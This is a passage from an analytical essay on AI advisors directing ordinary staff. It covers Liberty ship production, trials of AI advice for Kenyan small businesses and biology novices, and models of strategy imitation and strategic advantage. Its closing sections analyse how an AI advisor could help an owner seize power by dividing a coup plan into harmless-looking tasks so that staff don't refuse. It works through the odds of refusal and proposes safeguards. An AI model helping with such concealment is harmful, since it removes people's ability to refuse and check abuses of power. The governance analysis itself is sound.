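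Scheduling became harder too. A Liberty ship had more than a quarter of a million pieces, and large sections had to arrive at the slipway in the right order. Bedford remembered the paperwork as staggering. Kaiser employed *expediters* to find out why suppliers were late and fix the problem. One found that a crane factory had all its materials but no space, so the expediter rented a vacant lot and hired workers to assemble the cranes outdoors.

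An advisor far more capable than any human could do much of this work. The straight-lined hull was rejected partly because one firm had to produce all the drawings and there was no time to test a model. An advisor that could finish the drawings overnight and predict how the hull would behave at sea would have removed both objections, and the welders could have had a ship that was even easier to build. It could also have planned the order of assembly and noticed that the crane factory needed only space. But it would still have needed a crane to lift a deckhouse, and someone to test the steel in the cold to learn that it was brittle.

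Giving the designer more of the decisions also replaces many small, scattered mistakes with a few that every copy shares. A welder's slip weakens one seam on one ship, but every yard built the square hatch corner into ship after ship, and the yards had delivered hundreds before the board began its work in April 1943. This exchange is worthwhile if the designer seldom errs, but it makes rigorous testing of the first copies much more valuable.

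The ships' uniformity did make the fault easier to understand and correct. The naval architect J. Harvey Evans told Invention & Technology that so many nearly identical ships sailed in such bad conditions that everything that could happen to a ship happened. Once investigators knew where the cracks began, changing one set of drawings could protect every ship not yet built.

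## Trials of AI advice with novices and small businesses

The designers of the Liberty ship knew roughly who would weld it, but an AI assistant usually has only what its user has typed to go on, so it may give a thriving shopkeeper and a struggling one much the same answer. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested how such answers affect small businesses in Kenya. In the 2023 trial, 322 business owners received an assistant built on GPT-4. Another 318 received links to free business guides, which almost nobody seems to have used.

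The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and most made between $15 and $340 a month. Owners could use WhatsApp to ask the assistant anything about their business, and they reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the following months.

On average, the assistant made no detectable difference, but results differed by how well the owners' businesses had been doing beforehand, a comparison the researchers had registered in advance. In the *Management Science* version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker half did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, and the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The gain is less certain than the loss because the range of uncertainty for the stronger half just includes zero.

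The two halves asked similar questions and got similar advice. The median owner in each received 15 suggestions, and a statistical model trained on the owners' questions couldn't tell the halves apart. But they made different changes to their businesses. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues count how many owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing those changes:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
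|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

The researchers think weaker owners picked generic advice, such as cutting prices, that didn't suit their businesses. Stronger owners picked more specific ideas. One internet café started renting out gaming accessories, and a car wash began selling cold drinks to waiting customers.

Discounts and advertising can't be the whole explanation. Stronger owners without the assistant mentioned them about as often as weaker owners who had it, so they aren't harmful in themselves. The assistant led only about 12 more in every 100 weaker owners to mention them. To lower the whole group's income by 10%, those 12 would each have had to lose over 80% of theirs. Some owners who would have cut prices anyway may have cut them further, but other bad choices probably contributed too.

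The evidence that the assistant hurt weaker owners is stronger than the evidence about why. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems, but they dropped this explanation after analyzing the messages further. Both that explanation and the one that replaced it came from exploring the text after the main results were in. The seven measures they had planned in advance, such as time management, showed no consistent pattern.

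### A milk seller and a fast-food owner

The online appendix includes two full conversations. In the first, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did and was losing customers. The assistant offered five ideas, then five ways to carry out the one the seller chose. The seller then asked what else to sell, picked other dairy products from another list of five, and got five steps for selling them and five more for finding suppliers.

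The seller later reported that they had no reliable supplier and that customers didn't like the new products. The assistant suggested trade shows and free samples. When the seller said that yogurt hadn't worked, its suggestions included making cheese and running training workshops. In ten replies it made about 50 suggestions, most of them sensible for some dairy business. It never asked how much money or refrigeration the seller had, or why the yogurt had failed.

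In the second conversation, the owner of a fast-food joint beside a minibus terminus got a similar list but objected that unusual dishes would push prices beyond what customers could afford and that community events cost money. The assistant then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. The owner later pointed out that passengers passing through were a poor source of feedback, and the assistant suggested asking regulars. After a new special menu brought in "quite fair" returns, the owner asked about replacing the whole menu, and the assistant recommended adding one dish at a time.

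The fast-food owner's objections included facts that the first answer had lacked. The milk seller gave such facts only after trying the advice. The researchers chose these two conversations as examples, so the conversations don't show that weaker owners generally argue less. In both, though, the user had to do much of the work of fitting the advice to the business.

This happened even though the researchers had tried to make the advice easy to use. They spent months on the assistant's instructions and asked Kenyan business owners whether its answers were clear and practical. The final instructions were to learn about the business first, then give three to five "easy-to-implement" strategies in simple English and avoid costly solutions. Most of the suggestions were easy to start, but the assistant left the hard part, deciding which ones to follow, to the owner.

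### Choosing from a long list

A simple model shows why a long list of suggestions can widen the gap between users. Suppose an assistant makes $n$ suggestions, whose effects on profit follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The owner follows the one that looks best. If $r$ is the correlation between how good suggestions look to the owner and how good they really are, the expected effect is

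$$\mu + r\,\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $n$ suggestions exceeds the mean, on average. It is about 1.16 for five suggestions and 1.95 for 24, which is roughly the average number that Kenyan owners received.

Suppose the typical suggestion has no effect and $\sigma$ is 10 percentage points. An owner with good judgment ($r = 0.8$) gains about 9% from a list of five and 16% from a list of 24. An owner who can't tell good suggestions from bad gains nothing from either list. To lose 10%, an owner would need a correlation of about −0.5, meaning they tend to prefer the worse suggestions. That could happen if they choose the most familiar ideas and every competitor has already tried those. If owners don't tend to prefer worse suggestions, a 10% loss implies that the typical suggestion does harm.

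If the advisor's judgment is as good as the better owner's, it should choose for everyone and send a single suggestion. Both owners would then gain 16%. The one-line tip in the kitchen game worked much like this, but the algorithm there had complete information about the game. The Kenyan assistant couldn't see an owner's accounts, customers or competitors, so it had little basis for choosing.

In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers suggest giving such tools more data about the user's business and having them start with questions about the user's situation. They also suggest adding checklists for decisions and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins. Educate!, which runs business bootcamps for young people, began developing an AI coach along these lines in 2025. Users log their sales and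 expenses every day, and the coach calculates their profit, flags costs they seem to have left out and suggests immediate next steps. Human advisors are available if needed.

One of the Kenya researchers, David Holtz, told Columbia Business School that their assistant was "just a few tweaks away" from probably helping the great majority of people, but those tweaks have yet to be tested. A trial in Tanzania, *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, could help to settle whether he is right. Participants get structured business lessons by phone, a voice-based AI assistant, both or neither. If users mainly lack the judgment to choose among suggestions, the lessons should make the assistant more useful to them, so the gain from getting both should exceed the sum of the gains from each alone.

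*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) compares entrepreneurs who have a customized AI mentor with a control group. This can show whether the mentor works, but not whether customizing it mattered, because there is no third group using an ordinary assistant. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) adds a comparison with industry benchmarks to correct owners' overconfidence. Its final survey is in 2027.

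### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Kenyan owners needed judgment more than manual skill. Lab work requires both, and high scores on written tests don't show whether an AI model can help a beginner do it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help people with almost no laboratory experience, to learn how much AI lowers the barrier to work that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on a series of biology tasks for four hours a day, for up to eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI. The others could use both the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and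 Google DeepMind. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The instructions stated only the goals, so participants had to find the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a substantial benefit. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

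Other measures were more favourable to AI:

- More of the AI group got through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- On one task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance.
- A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The range of uncertainty runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect and even some harm.

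The researchers devised the combined analysis after seeing that few people had finished. It suggests that AI helped a little, but that these models are unlikely to have turned novices into competent laboratory workers.

How much the models helped depended on the task. In the task where the AI group did better, the models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions. In another task, the models had to specify exactly the right materials and often got them wrong. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were correct about as often. An expert might have spotted the errors, but a novice has little basis for doing so.

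Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration conveys manual technique and the look of a healthy sample better than text does. Participants with AI could also have shown the models photographs of their work, but 40% never did. Between the second week and the last, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more confident that it would have helped.

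### The same generation of models at a desk

In the same month, another study found a much larger benefit for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some of them. Many of the AI models were the same as in the laboratory trial. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The paper's headline figure of about four times is a ratio of odds. On three of the four sets of questions that experts also answered, novices with AI scored higher than experts without it.

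Yet the models often did better alone than novices did using them, scoring 49% against the novices' 25% on one set of questions. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to AI tended to do better.

In Kenya, following some of the advice seems to have hurt weaker business owners, so deferring more is not a safe rule for everyone. A model that knows the subject has everything it needs to answer a test question, whereas the owner has much of the information it needs to give advice about a shop. People should defer more when the advisor already has the relevant facts, but recognizing when it does may itself take expertise.

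One exception in the desk study was a set of tasks for which all participants received the key scientific paper. Those with AI scored 53% and those without it 58%, which isn't a meaningful difference. Choosing the right document for people may have given them most of the help a chatbot would have. However, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks, which weakens the comparison.

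### Wrong advice or unusable advice

These disappointing results could mean either that the advice was not good enough or that it was good but too hard for these people to execute. The difference matters because better models will fix the first problem without any special effort to tailor the advice to the user.

The laboratory trial gives some support to the first explanation. Participants did better with AI on the task where it gave usable instructions, but not on the task where it often chose the wrong materials. A model that made fewer such errors would presumably have helped more. The Kenyan assistant used GPT-4, and the two biology studies mostly used models from mid-2025. Today's models are far more capable, so the success rates in these trials are a poor guide to what people could achieve with AI now.

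The desk study supports the second explanation. When a model scores 49% alone and 25% when a novice uses it, much of the loss must occur between the model's answer and the one the novice submits. Better models won't necessarily close that gap, and it could widen if models improve faster than people's ability to use them. The preference for video also supports this explanation, since a beginner may be unable to make a hand movement from a correct written description.

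The Kenya results fit both explanations, because whether advice is good can depend on who receives it. Making cheese might suit a dairy with spare refrigeration but not the milk seller. A more capable model would probably ask about refrigeration before suggesting cheese, or infer from the seller's questions that yogurt was too ambitious. Some of what looks like poor execution may therefore disappear as models get better at finding out whom they are advising. But more knowledge won't solve the problem if a model still gives every user the same theoretically excellent answer.

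None of the three studies can separate the two explanations properly, because none of them compared different ways of giving the same advice.

### Guidance while people work

Users would have to describe less of their problem if an AI advisor could see the workbench. Several projects in 2026 put AI guidance on cameras and headsets so it can respond while people work.

*WeldAR* (2026) compares a headset that displays guidance during live welding with ordinary instructional videos. The researchers recruited 26 people who had never trained as welders, and analysed complete data for 24 of them. Video is a demanding comparison because the laboratory novices rated it highly. But the headset differs from video in several ways, including when and where the guidance appears, so a difference in results wouldn't show which of these mattered.

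*Generative Tutorial* (2026) varies the pictures and videos that participants see while doing practical tasks, such as preparing ingredients and shaping materials. For half of the tasks, somebody made them in advance. For the other half, an AI system generates them during the work from camera views of the participant's own workspace. The steps and screen layout stay the same, so a difference in performance would come mainly from fitting the pictures to the person's situation, although the generated pictures could also contain mistakes that the prepared ones don't.

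Live guidance can help someone finish a job without teaching them to do it. A review of smart glasses, *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), recommends that studies of training measure separately whether learners complete the task, remember it later, can apply it to a new case, and can do it without the glasses. An organization that will carry out a plan once only needs workers to complete the task. A shipyard that wants its two-hundredth ship to take less labour than its first also needs the other three, unless its welders will always have the glasses.

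### How to compare ordinary and user-designed advice

A better trial would compare three groups. The same AI model would give one group the plan it rates as optimal and another the plan it predicts those particular people will do best with. The third group would work without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that all groups use identical screens apart from the AI features, because otherwise a better interface could look like better advice.

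The researchers would then have to measure the quality of each plan separately from how well people carried it out. Suppose the ordinary plan is worth 100 when done correctly, but only 60% of the novices attempt it and 30% of those do it correctly. Its average value is then 18. If the user-designed plan is worth only 70, but 80% attempt it and 60% of those succeed, its average value is about 34.

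Researchers couldn't tell from the 18 and the 34 alone whether the ordinary plan was wrong or merely too hard. They could find out by also giving both plans to experts. If experts get close to 100 from the ordinary plan, the novices' problem is execution. If experts do badly with it too, the advice is at fault, and a better model might be enough to fix it.

The trial also needs a detailed record of what people do with the advice. The guidelines suggest defining compliance by a clear threshold, such as using the assigned AI tool for more than 80% of tasks. That is useful for checking that the groups differed in their use of the tool, but people can use it often without following its advice. The Kenya researchers had to infer which advice people had followed by reading their descriptions of changes to their businesses. Ideally, observers would record which pieces of advice each person tried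 and whether they carried them out as described.

The guidelines also recommend measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI before assigning them to groups. Researchers could then report results separately for weaker and stronger participants, since the average in Kenya hid the harm to weaker participants. Advice designed for its users could have the opposite effect, helping weaker people but holding back stronger ones. Some chess engines held back partners who were stronger than the engines were designed for.

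Such a trial would probably have to be large. If 6.6% of novices succeed with one kind of advice and 13.2% with the other, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly four times as many as in the laboratory trial. They could use fewer people by choosing an easier task or counting intermediate steps. But counting steps alone would be risky, because the coached birth attendants in India carried out far more of their checklist without any detectable fall in deaths.

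## Whether a plan simple enough for ordinary staff can give a decisive edge

Advice designed for the people who will use it could do well in a trial and still give its owner no lasting lead, because rivals may be able to carry out the same simple plan just as easily. A decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, would require a plan that greatly improves its owner's performance and that rivals can't soon match.

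### A tenfold gain from ordinary workers

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that ordinary people could achieve a great deal under a superhuman advisor. They expect AI to master planning and supervision before robots can replace manual workers, and to direct people in the meantime. Workers might wear phones whose cameras and microphones let the AI watch what they do and advise them from moment to moment. The AI could also use the recordings to improve how whole factories run, and could track everyone involved in a complicated project to keep it on course.

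Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. The gain would come only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

| Source of the gain | Increase in output | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm compared with the average |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 times | Top firms compared with the average |
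| More manual workers | about 2 times | People leaving desk jobs that AI has taken over |

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to get 12, which they round to 10. The first comes from studies of mostly manual jobs, in which workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. If output follows a normal distribution, only about one worker in 740 does that well, and AI would have to bring everyone up to that level. For organizations, they use firms two standard deviations above the mean, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average. They chose a lower threshold for firms because AI can't quickly improve a firm's equipment. They give no calculation for the third factor.

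Multiplying the factors counts some of the gain twice. The figure for workers compares people within one firm, but the figure for firms includes any advantage that top firms get from hiring better people. Once AI has brought every worker up to the highest standard, that part of the gap between firms has already been closed. If better workers explain a factor of 1.7 in the threefold gap, better organization contributes only another factor of 1.7.

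The third factor also looks too high for the world as a whole. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) estimate that knowledge workers make up 20% to 30% of the global labour force. If a quarter of all workers moved from knowledge work to manual jobs, the number of manual workers would rise by a third. It could double only in a country where about half of the workforce does knowledge work.

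More workers also need machines to work with. In a standard economic model with fixed equipment, output grows in proportion to labour raised to a power of about 0.6. Applying these corrections one after another lowers the estimate a good deal:

| Assumptions | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Original factors | 12 times |
| Better organization adds only 1.7 times | 6.9 times |
| The number of manual workers also rises by only a third | 4.6 times |
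| Equipment also stays the same | 3.1 times |

The overlap is a guess, and AI might push people beyond today's best workers, so threefold isn't a ceiling.

Critics disagreed about whether the published estimate was too low or too high. One argued that productivity differs far more between countries than within a firm, so a company that hired low-paid workers in India and had AI direct them might gain much more than tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar agreed that their analysis suits the United States better and may be too conservative elsewhere, but added that something other than workers' ability might limit output there.

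Another critic pointed out that metal and chemical plants already run day and night, so better-directed workers would add little there. Light manufacturing runs about 100 hours a week, according to an estimate the critic got from OpenAI's o3 model, so running it nonstop would raise output by at most 68%. The critic thought factories couldn't make ten times as much of the same goods, but might produce ten times as much value by switching to products such as robots.

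Past gains have been smaller. The four largest Liberty shipyards came to build about 2.7 times as many ships per hour of labour as they had at first, and that took new cranes as well as practice. But even a threefold gain would be enormous if only one country had it. A country that makes a quarter of the world's goods would make half of them if it tripled its output, and 77% if it increased its output tenfold. If every country tripled its output, its share would still be a quarter.

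### Hard to find and easy to follow

A plan can be hard to find but easy to carry out, just as anyone can open a safe once they know which of a million combinations is right. In a kitchen game, fewer than 1% of players who weren't given a tip found the fastest schedule for working without a chef, although its key rule is only four words long.

A plan can be simple without being weak or obvious. An advisor far more capable than any human could presumably find many such plans, and staff could carry them out without understanding how it found them. However, anyone else who learns such a plan can use it too.

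### Why intricate strategies are hard to copy

Researchers distinguish *replication*, in which an organization repeats its own success elsewhere, from *imitation*, in which a rival copies that success. In *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, Rivkin (2000) modelled imitation without the usual barriers, such as scarce resources, to see whether complexity alone could stop it.

In this kind of model, a strategy is a list of $N$ decisions. Ethiraj, Levinthal and Roy (2008), in *The Dual Role of Modularity*, give each decision two options, such as whether or not to organize work in groups. How much a decision contributes to performance depends on the option chosen and on certain other decisions. The value of the strategy is the average contribution,

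$$V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\omega_i(d_i;D_i),$$

where $d_i$ is the option chosen for decision $i$, $D_i$ stands for the decisions that affect its contribution, and $\omega_i$ is the contribution itself. The computer draws $\omega_i$ at random between 0 and 1 for each combination of options.

Suppose an airline has to make two such decisions, and its profits would be as follows (the figures are invented):

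| | Slow turnaround | Fast turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| Routes through a hub | 60 | 45 |
| Direct routes | 50 | 80 |

Planes at a hub have to wait for connecting passengers, so fast turnarounds hurt an airline that uses a hub. Direct routes don't help an airline whose planes stand idle between flights. A hub airline with slow turnarounds earns 60 and would earn less if it made either change alone, so it will never find the combination worth 80 by trying one change at a time. It is stuck on a *local peak*, a strategy that no single change can improve.

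If decisions don't interact, there is only one peak, and a firm with 24 yes-or-no decisions can find it by testing each decision once. If every decision affects every other, each of the 16.8 million combinations has an unrelated random value. On average, one combination in 25 is then better than all 24 combinations that differ from it by one decision, so there are about 670,000 local peaks, most of them much worse than the best one.

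Rivkin used the theory of NP-completeness, which concerns how quickly problems become harder as they grow, to show that finding the best strategy is intractable when decisions interact. Firms that improve one decision at a time soon get stuck with an inferior strategy that no single change would improve. Firms that try to copy a successful rival's whole strategy suffer large losses from small errors. This could explain why some winning strategies remain unmatched even though everyone can study them.

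### The owner's head start

The same complexity can stop an owner from repeating its own success. *Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) finds in a simulation that rivals can copy a simple strategy as readily as its owner can, and that a very intricate one is equally hard for both to copy. At moderate complexity, the owner can copy its own success more easily than rivals can, provided it knows more than they do about why the original worked.

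A simplified calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each benefit of a strategy depends on $m$ decisions and disappears if an organization gets even one of them wrong. An organization that copies each decision correctly with probability $q$ then keeps a share $q^m$ of the benefits. Suppose the owner gets each decision right 95% of the time and a rival 80%:

| Decisions behind each benefit | Share the owner keeps | Share the rival keeps |
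|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | 81% | 41% |
| 8 | 66% | 17% |
| 24 | 29% | 0.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 0% |

The gap is widest, at about 50 percentage points, when each benefit depends on eight or nine decisions. If the rival knew less and got 60% of decisions right, the gap would reach 70 points with only five decisions. If the rival copied as accurately as the owner, there would be no gap at any level of complexity.

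The owner of a very simple plan should therefore expect rivals to copy it. But a complex strategy can be made up of simple jobs. An airline's mechanics, schedulers and gate staff can each have easy tasks while the advisor works out how the tasks fit together. The danger is that interactions between tasks magnify the staff's mistakes as well as imitators' mistakes, since carrying out a decision wrongly loses the same benefit as copying it wrongly.

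Chains of shops and restaurants depend on this kind of head start. *Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) describes how a chain first creates and refines its business model, then stops changing it and repeats it on a large scale. An advisor could help with both stages by telling a new branch which details matter and which the branch can safely change, while a rival would have to guess from outside.

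### Plans made of separate parts

Dividing a large plan into modules simplifies it, because each team can do its own part without knowing much about the others. Ethiraj and colleagues tested how this affects imitation by simulating 100 firms, each with 24 decisions in four groups of six and 120 dependencies between decisions.

In the fully modular design, all 120 dependencies lay within groups of decisions. The nearly modular design moved three of them to connect different groups, and the non-modular design placed them all at random. Firms spent 100 rounds improving their own decisions, and then the worst tenth copied whole groups of decisions from the best tenth.

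The fully modular and nearly modular firms improved about equally well, and both did much better than the non-modular ones. But once other firms began copying them, the leaders with fully modular designs gradually lost their entire advantage. Leaders with nearly modular designs kept some of theirs, because the copiers missed the connections between groups. Copying non-modular designs made the copiers perform worse, because the copied parts didn't fit the rest of the firm.

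Frequent-flier programmes had little connection with the rest of an American airline's business, and competitors soon copied them. Southwest Airlines combined short direct flights, quick turnarounds and a standardized fleet, and airlines that copied only some of these features benefited less. Ethiraj and colleagues also suggest that IBM may have weakened its position when it made its System/360 computers modular. The design sped up improvement but also made it easier for other companies to sell compatible devices.

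An advisor could therefore give staff nearly separate tasks and manage a few connections between them itself. For example, it might tell the packing team to change its schedule whenever the delivery team changes its route. Neither team would find this difficult, and a rival that copied each team's methods would still miss the connection.

This protection is weaker against a capable copier. The nearly modular leaders' advantage almost vanished when copiers could also copy the connections. Ethiraj and colleagues expect it to vanish completely if copiers also judge each change by its effect on the whole firm. A rival's advisor could well do both. Small copying errors, however, protected even the fully modular leaders.

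These results come from simulated firms with random payoffs, so the exact gaps mean little for real firms, but there is some evidence that the mechanism is real. *When mimicry leads to divergence* studies esports teams, where researchers can directly observe choices and coordination. It finds that teams have more trouble imitating competitors whose decisions depend on one another in different ways, but that strong communication or shared experience helps them overcome this.

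### A method everyone knows and few can use

Rivals sometimes fail to copy a method even when they can read about it in a manual. In the 2004 book *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that by the end of the First World War, armies had learned to survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, and moving in small groups while other troops kept the enemy under fire. Infantry, artillery and tanks worked closely together, and defenders held positions in depth, with reserves behind them.

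Biddle called this the *modern system* and argued that it explains success in battle better than numbers or technology alone. Armies have known about it for a century, but many still can't carry it out. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraqi Republican Guard crews placed their vehicles behind piles of loose sand, which made the vehicles easier to find and couldn't stop a tank shell.

The modern system requires extensive training, because small groups have to coordinate without standing close together. It also has political drawbacks. Defending in depth means giving up some territory at first. Dispersed units need junior leaders whom the ruler trusts to act alone, so a ruler who fears a coup may prefer an army that fights badly.

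Biddle's argument supports both sides of the question. An advisor that taught ordinary soldiers to use the modern system could give their army a large advantage without inventing anything. Many hospitals similarly had the right drugs for bleeding after birth but seldom gave them all. But the modern system is hard to copy partly because it is hard to learn. If an advisor found an easy way to teach it, rivals could copy the teaching, and the army would keep its advantage only over those with political reasons to refuse.

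### Staying ahead with new plans

An advisor's owner might not need to protect any single plan, because the advisor can keep producing new ones. Suppose each plan raises output per worker by 20%, a new one comes every six months, and rivals take 12 months to copy it. The owner introduces its third plan just as rivals finish copying the first, so it stays two plans ahead and its output per worker is $1.2^2 = 1.44$ times theirs.

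In general, if each plan adds a fraction $g$, a new plan comes every $t$ months and copying takes $c$ months, the lead is about

$$(1+g)^{c/t}-1.$$

| Months between plans | Months to copy one | Lead with 20% plans |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 44% |
| 3 | 12 | 107% |
| 6 | 6 | 20% |
| 6 | 3 | 10% on average |
| 12 | 24 | 44% |

The lead doesn't grow over time. After five years in the original example, the owner produces 6.2 times as much as it did at the start and its rivals produce 4.3 times as much, but the ratio between them is still 1.44.

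A lead of 44% could be decisive in some markets. A company that gets 44% more output for the same cost can charge 31% less per unit, and many competitors couldn't match that price for long. The lead would matter less in war. In Frederick Lanchester's model of combat, an army's strength is proportional to the effectiveness of each soldier and to the square of the number of soldiers, so an enemy with 20% more soldiers would cancel out the lead. World domination would take far more than 44%. A country that makes a quarter of the world's goods would raise its share to only about a third by making 44% more.

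Scale can easily outweigh novelty. A rival three times as large that uses last year's plans still produces about twice as much as the owner of the new plan. The Liberty ship had an old engine and a British hull design, so America's advantage came mostly from having enough yards, steel and workers to build 2,700 of them.

A temporary lead could still become decisive if the owner used it to reach something that grows by itself. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that once robots can build more robots, their number might at first double about once a year, and that the growth would then accelerate. At that initial rate, a one-year head start would mean having twice as many robots, but if the number doubled every three months, it would mean having 16 times as many. Ordinary staff would have helped the owner get there first, but robots would by then be carrying out the plans, so the lead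 would no longer depend on how well staff could follow simple instructions.

### How quickly people can change

The lead also depends on whether staff can carry out the new plans. If only half of the plans succeed and the rest add nothing, the expected lead in the original example falls from 44% to 21%. Suppose the advisor switches to simpler plans that add only 12% each but succeed 90% of the time. If rivals still need 12 months to copy them, the expected lead is about 23%. If rivals need only six months, the lead falls to 11%, even though the owner produces more with the simpler plans than it would with the harder ones.

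Frequent changes also interrupt practice. The largest Liberty shipyards got faster by building the same ship hundreds of times, and staff whose advisor replaced the plan every few months would miss some of that improvement.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect limits like these to determine how quickly AI affects society. They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

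Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such obstacles as permanent. They criticize both people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle and people who insist on keeping institutions as they are. For drugs, they want to know which barriers prevent faster testing and how regulators could change. A capable advisor could presumably work on that problem too. Their article announces a new research organization, so it sets out their position and plans more than it tests them.

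*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that in safety-critical fields, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. Davidson and Hadshar accept part of this view. They think organizations could in principle start using AI to direct human workers quite quickly, but that the actual speed will depend on regulation and people's ability to adapt.

The owner's lead can be just as large when organizations change slowly, because its rivals are also slow to copy its plans. If the owner needs 12 months to adopt each plan and its rivals need 24 to copy one, it is two plans ahead, a lead of 44%. The lead would be the same if they needed six and 12 months. The owner increases its lead only by speeding up relative to its rivals. If plans designed for its staff let it adopt a new one every four months while rivals still needed 12 to copy one, it would be three plans ahead, a lead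 of 73%.

The time it takes to retrain ordinary staff limits how quickly an advisor's owner can overwhelm everyone else. In theory, an advisor that produced a useful plan every month would put its owner 12 plans ahead after a year, with almost nine times its rivals' output, but few hospitals or shipyards could retrain their staff that often. An owner who relies on ordinary people therefore gives rivals more time to respond than one with fully automated factories would.

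### When rivals have advisors too

All these leads apply only if rivals have to wait for the owner's plans. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available, in which case rivals could ask their own advisors for plans. If a rival's advisor finds each plan three months after the owner's does, and its staff can adopt the plan immediately, the average lead is only 10%. If both advisors are equally good, any remaining lead must come from better execution, more resources or different goals.

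A rival's advisor could also work out the owner's plan from job advertisements, purchases and finished products. The simplest plans would be the easiest to reconstruct, and an employee could reveal one in a sentence. If 1,000 employees know a plan and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

An owner could make the plan harder to steal by telling each employee only what they need for their own task. But this would also make it harder for employees to recognize a plan they ought to refuse.

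### Whether staff could still refuse

An owner seeking to dominate others usually needs many people's help. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has historically been a crucial check on power. Soldiers often refuse to help with coups, and whistleblowers make it harder for companies to get away with misconduct. In the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, the US attorney general and deputy attorney general left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

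Davidson and colleagues worry that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the staff who might refuse to carry out a harmful plan. Even before staff are replaced, an AI advisor could make refusal less likely by dividing the plan into tasks that each look harmless. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and anyone who understands its purpose has a 5% chance of refusing. If all 100 understand it, the chance that nobody refuses is about 0.6%. If only five do, the chance is about 77%.

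That calculation assumes people decide independently, although one refusal often encourages others. It also assumes that a single refusal matters. In 1973 the next official in line carried out the dismissal, though the resignations helped turn it into a public scandal. Someone who refuses is easier to replace when the task is simple, because a new person can learn it quickly.

Hiding a plan's purpose makes it more fragile, because soldiers who know only their route can't look for another way when a bridge is gone. Some tasks, such as surrounding a parliament, also reveal their purpose to the troops however finely a planner divides them. Unfortunately, a coup may not need many people or a plan that survives many surprises. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

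They recommend that AI developers train systems to refuse to help with coups and give several independent groups access to the most capable systems. An advisor whose plans depend on people could also make it a rule to tell everyone who carries out a plan its true purpose, as a mission order does. An owner planning a coup would then have to reveal it to the soldiers involved. The rule would make some commercial secrets harder to keep, but most legitimate owners would lose little.
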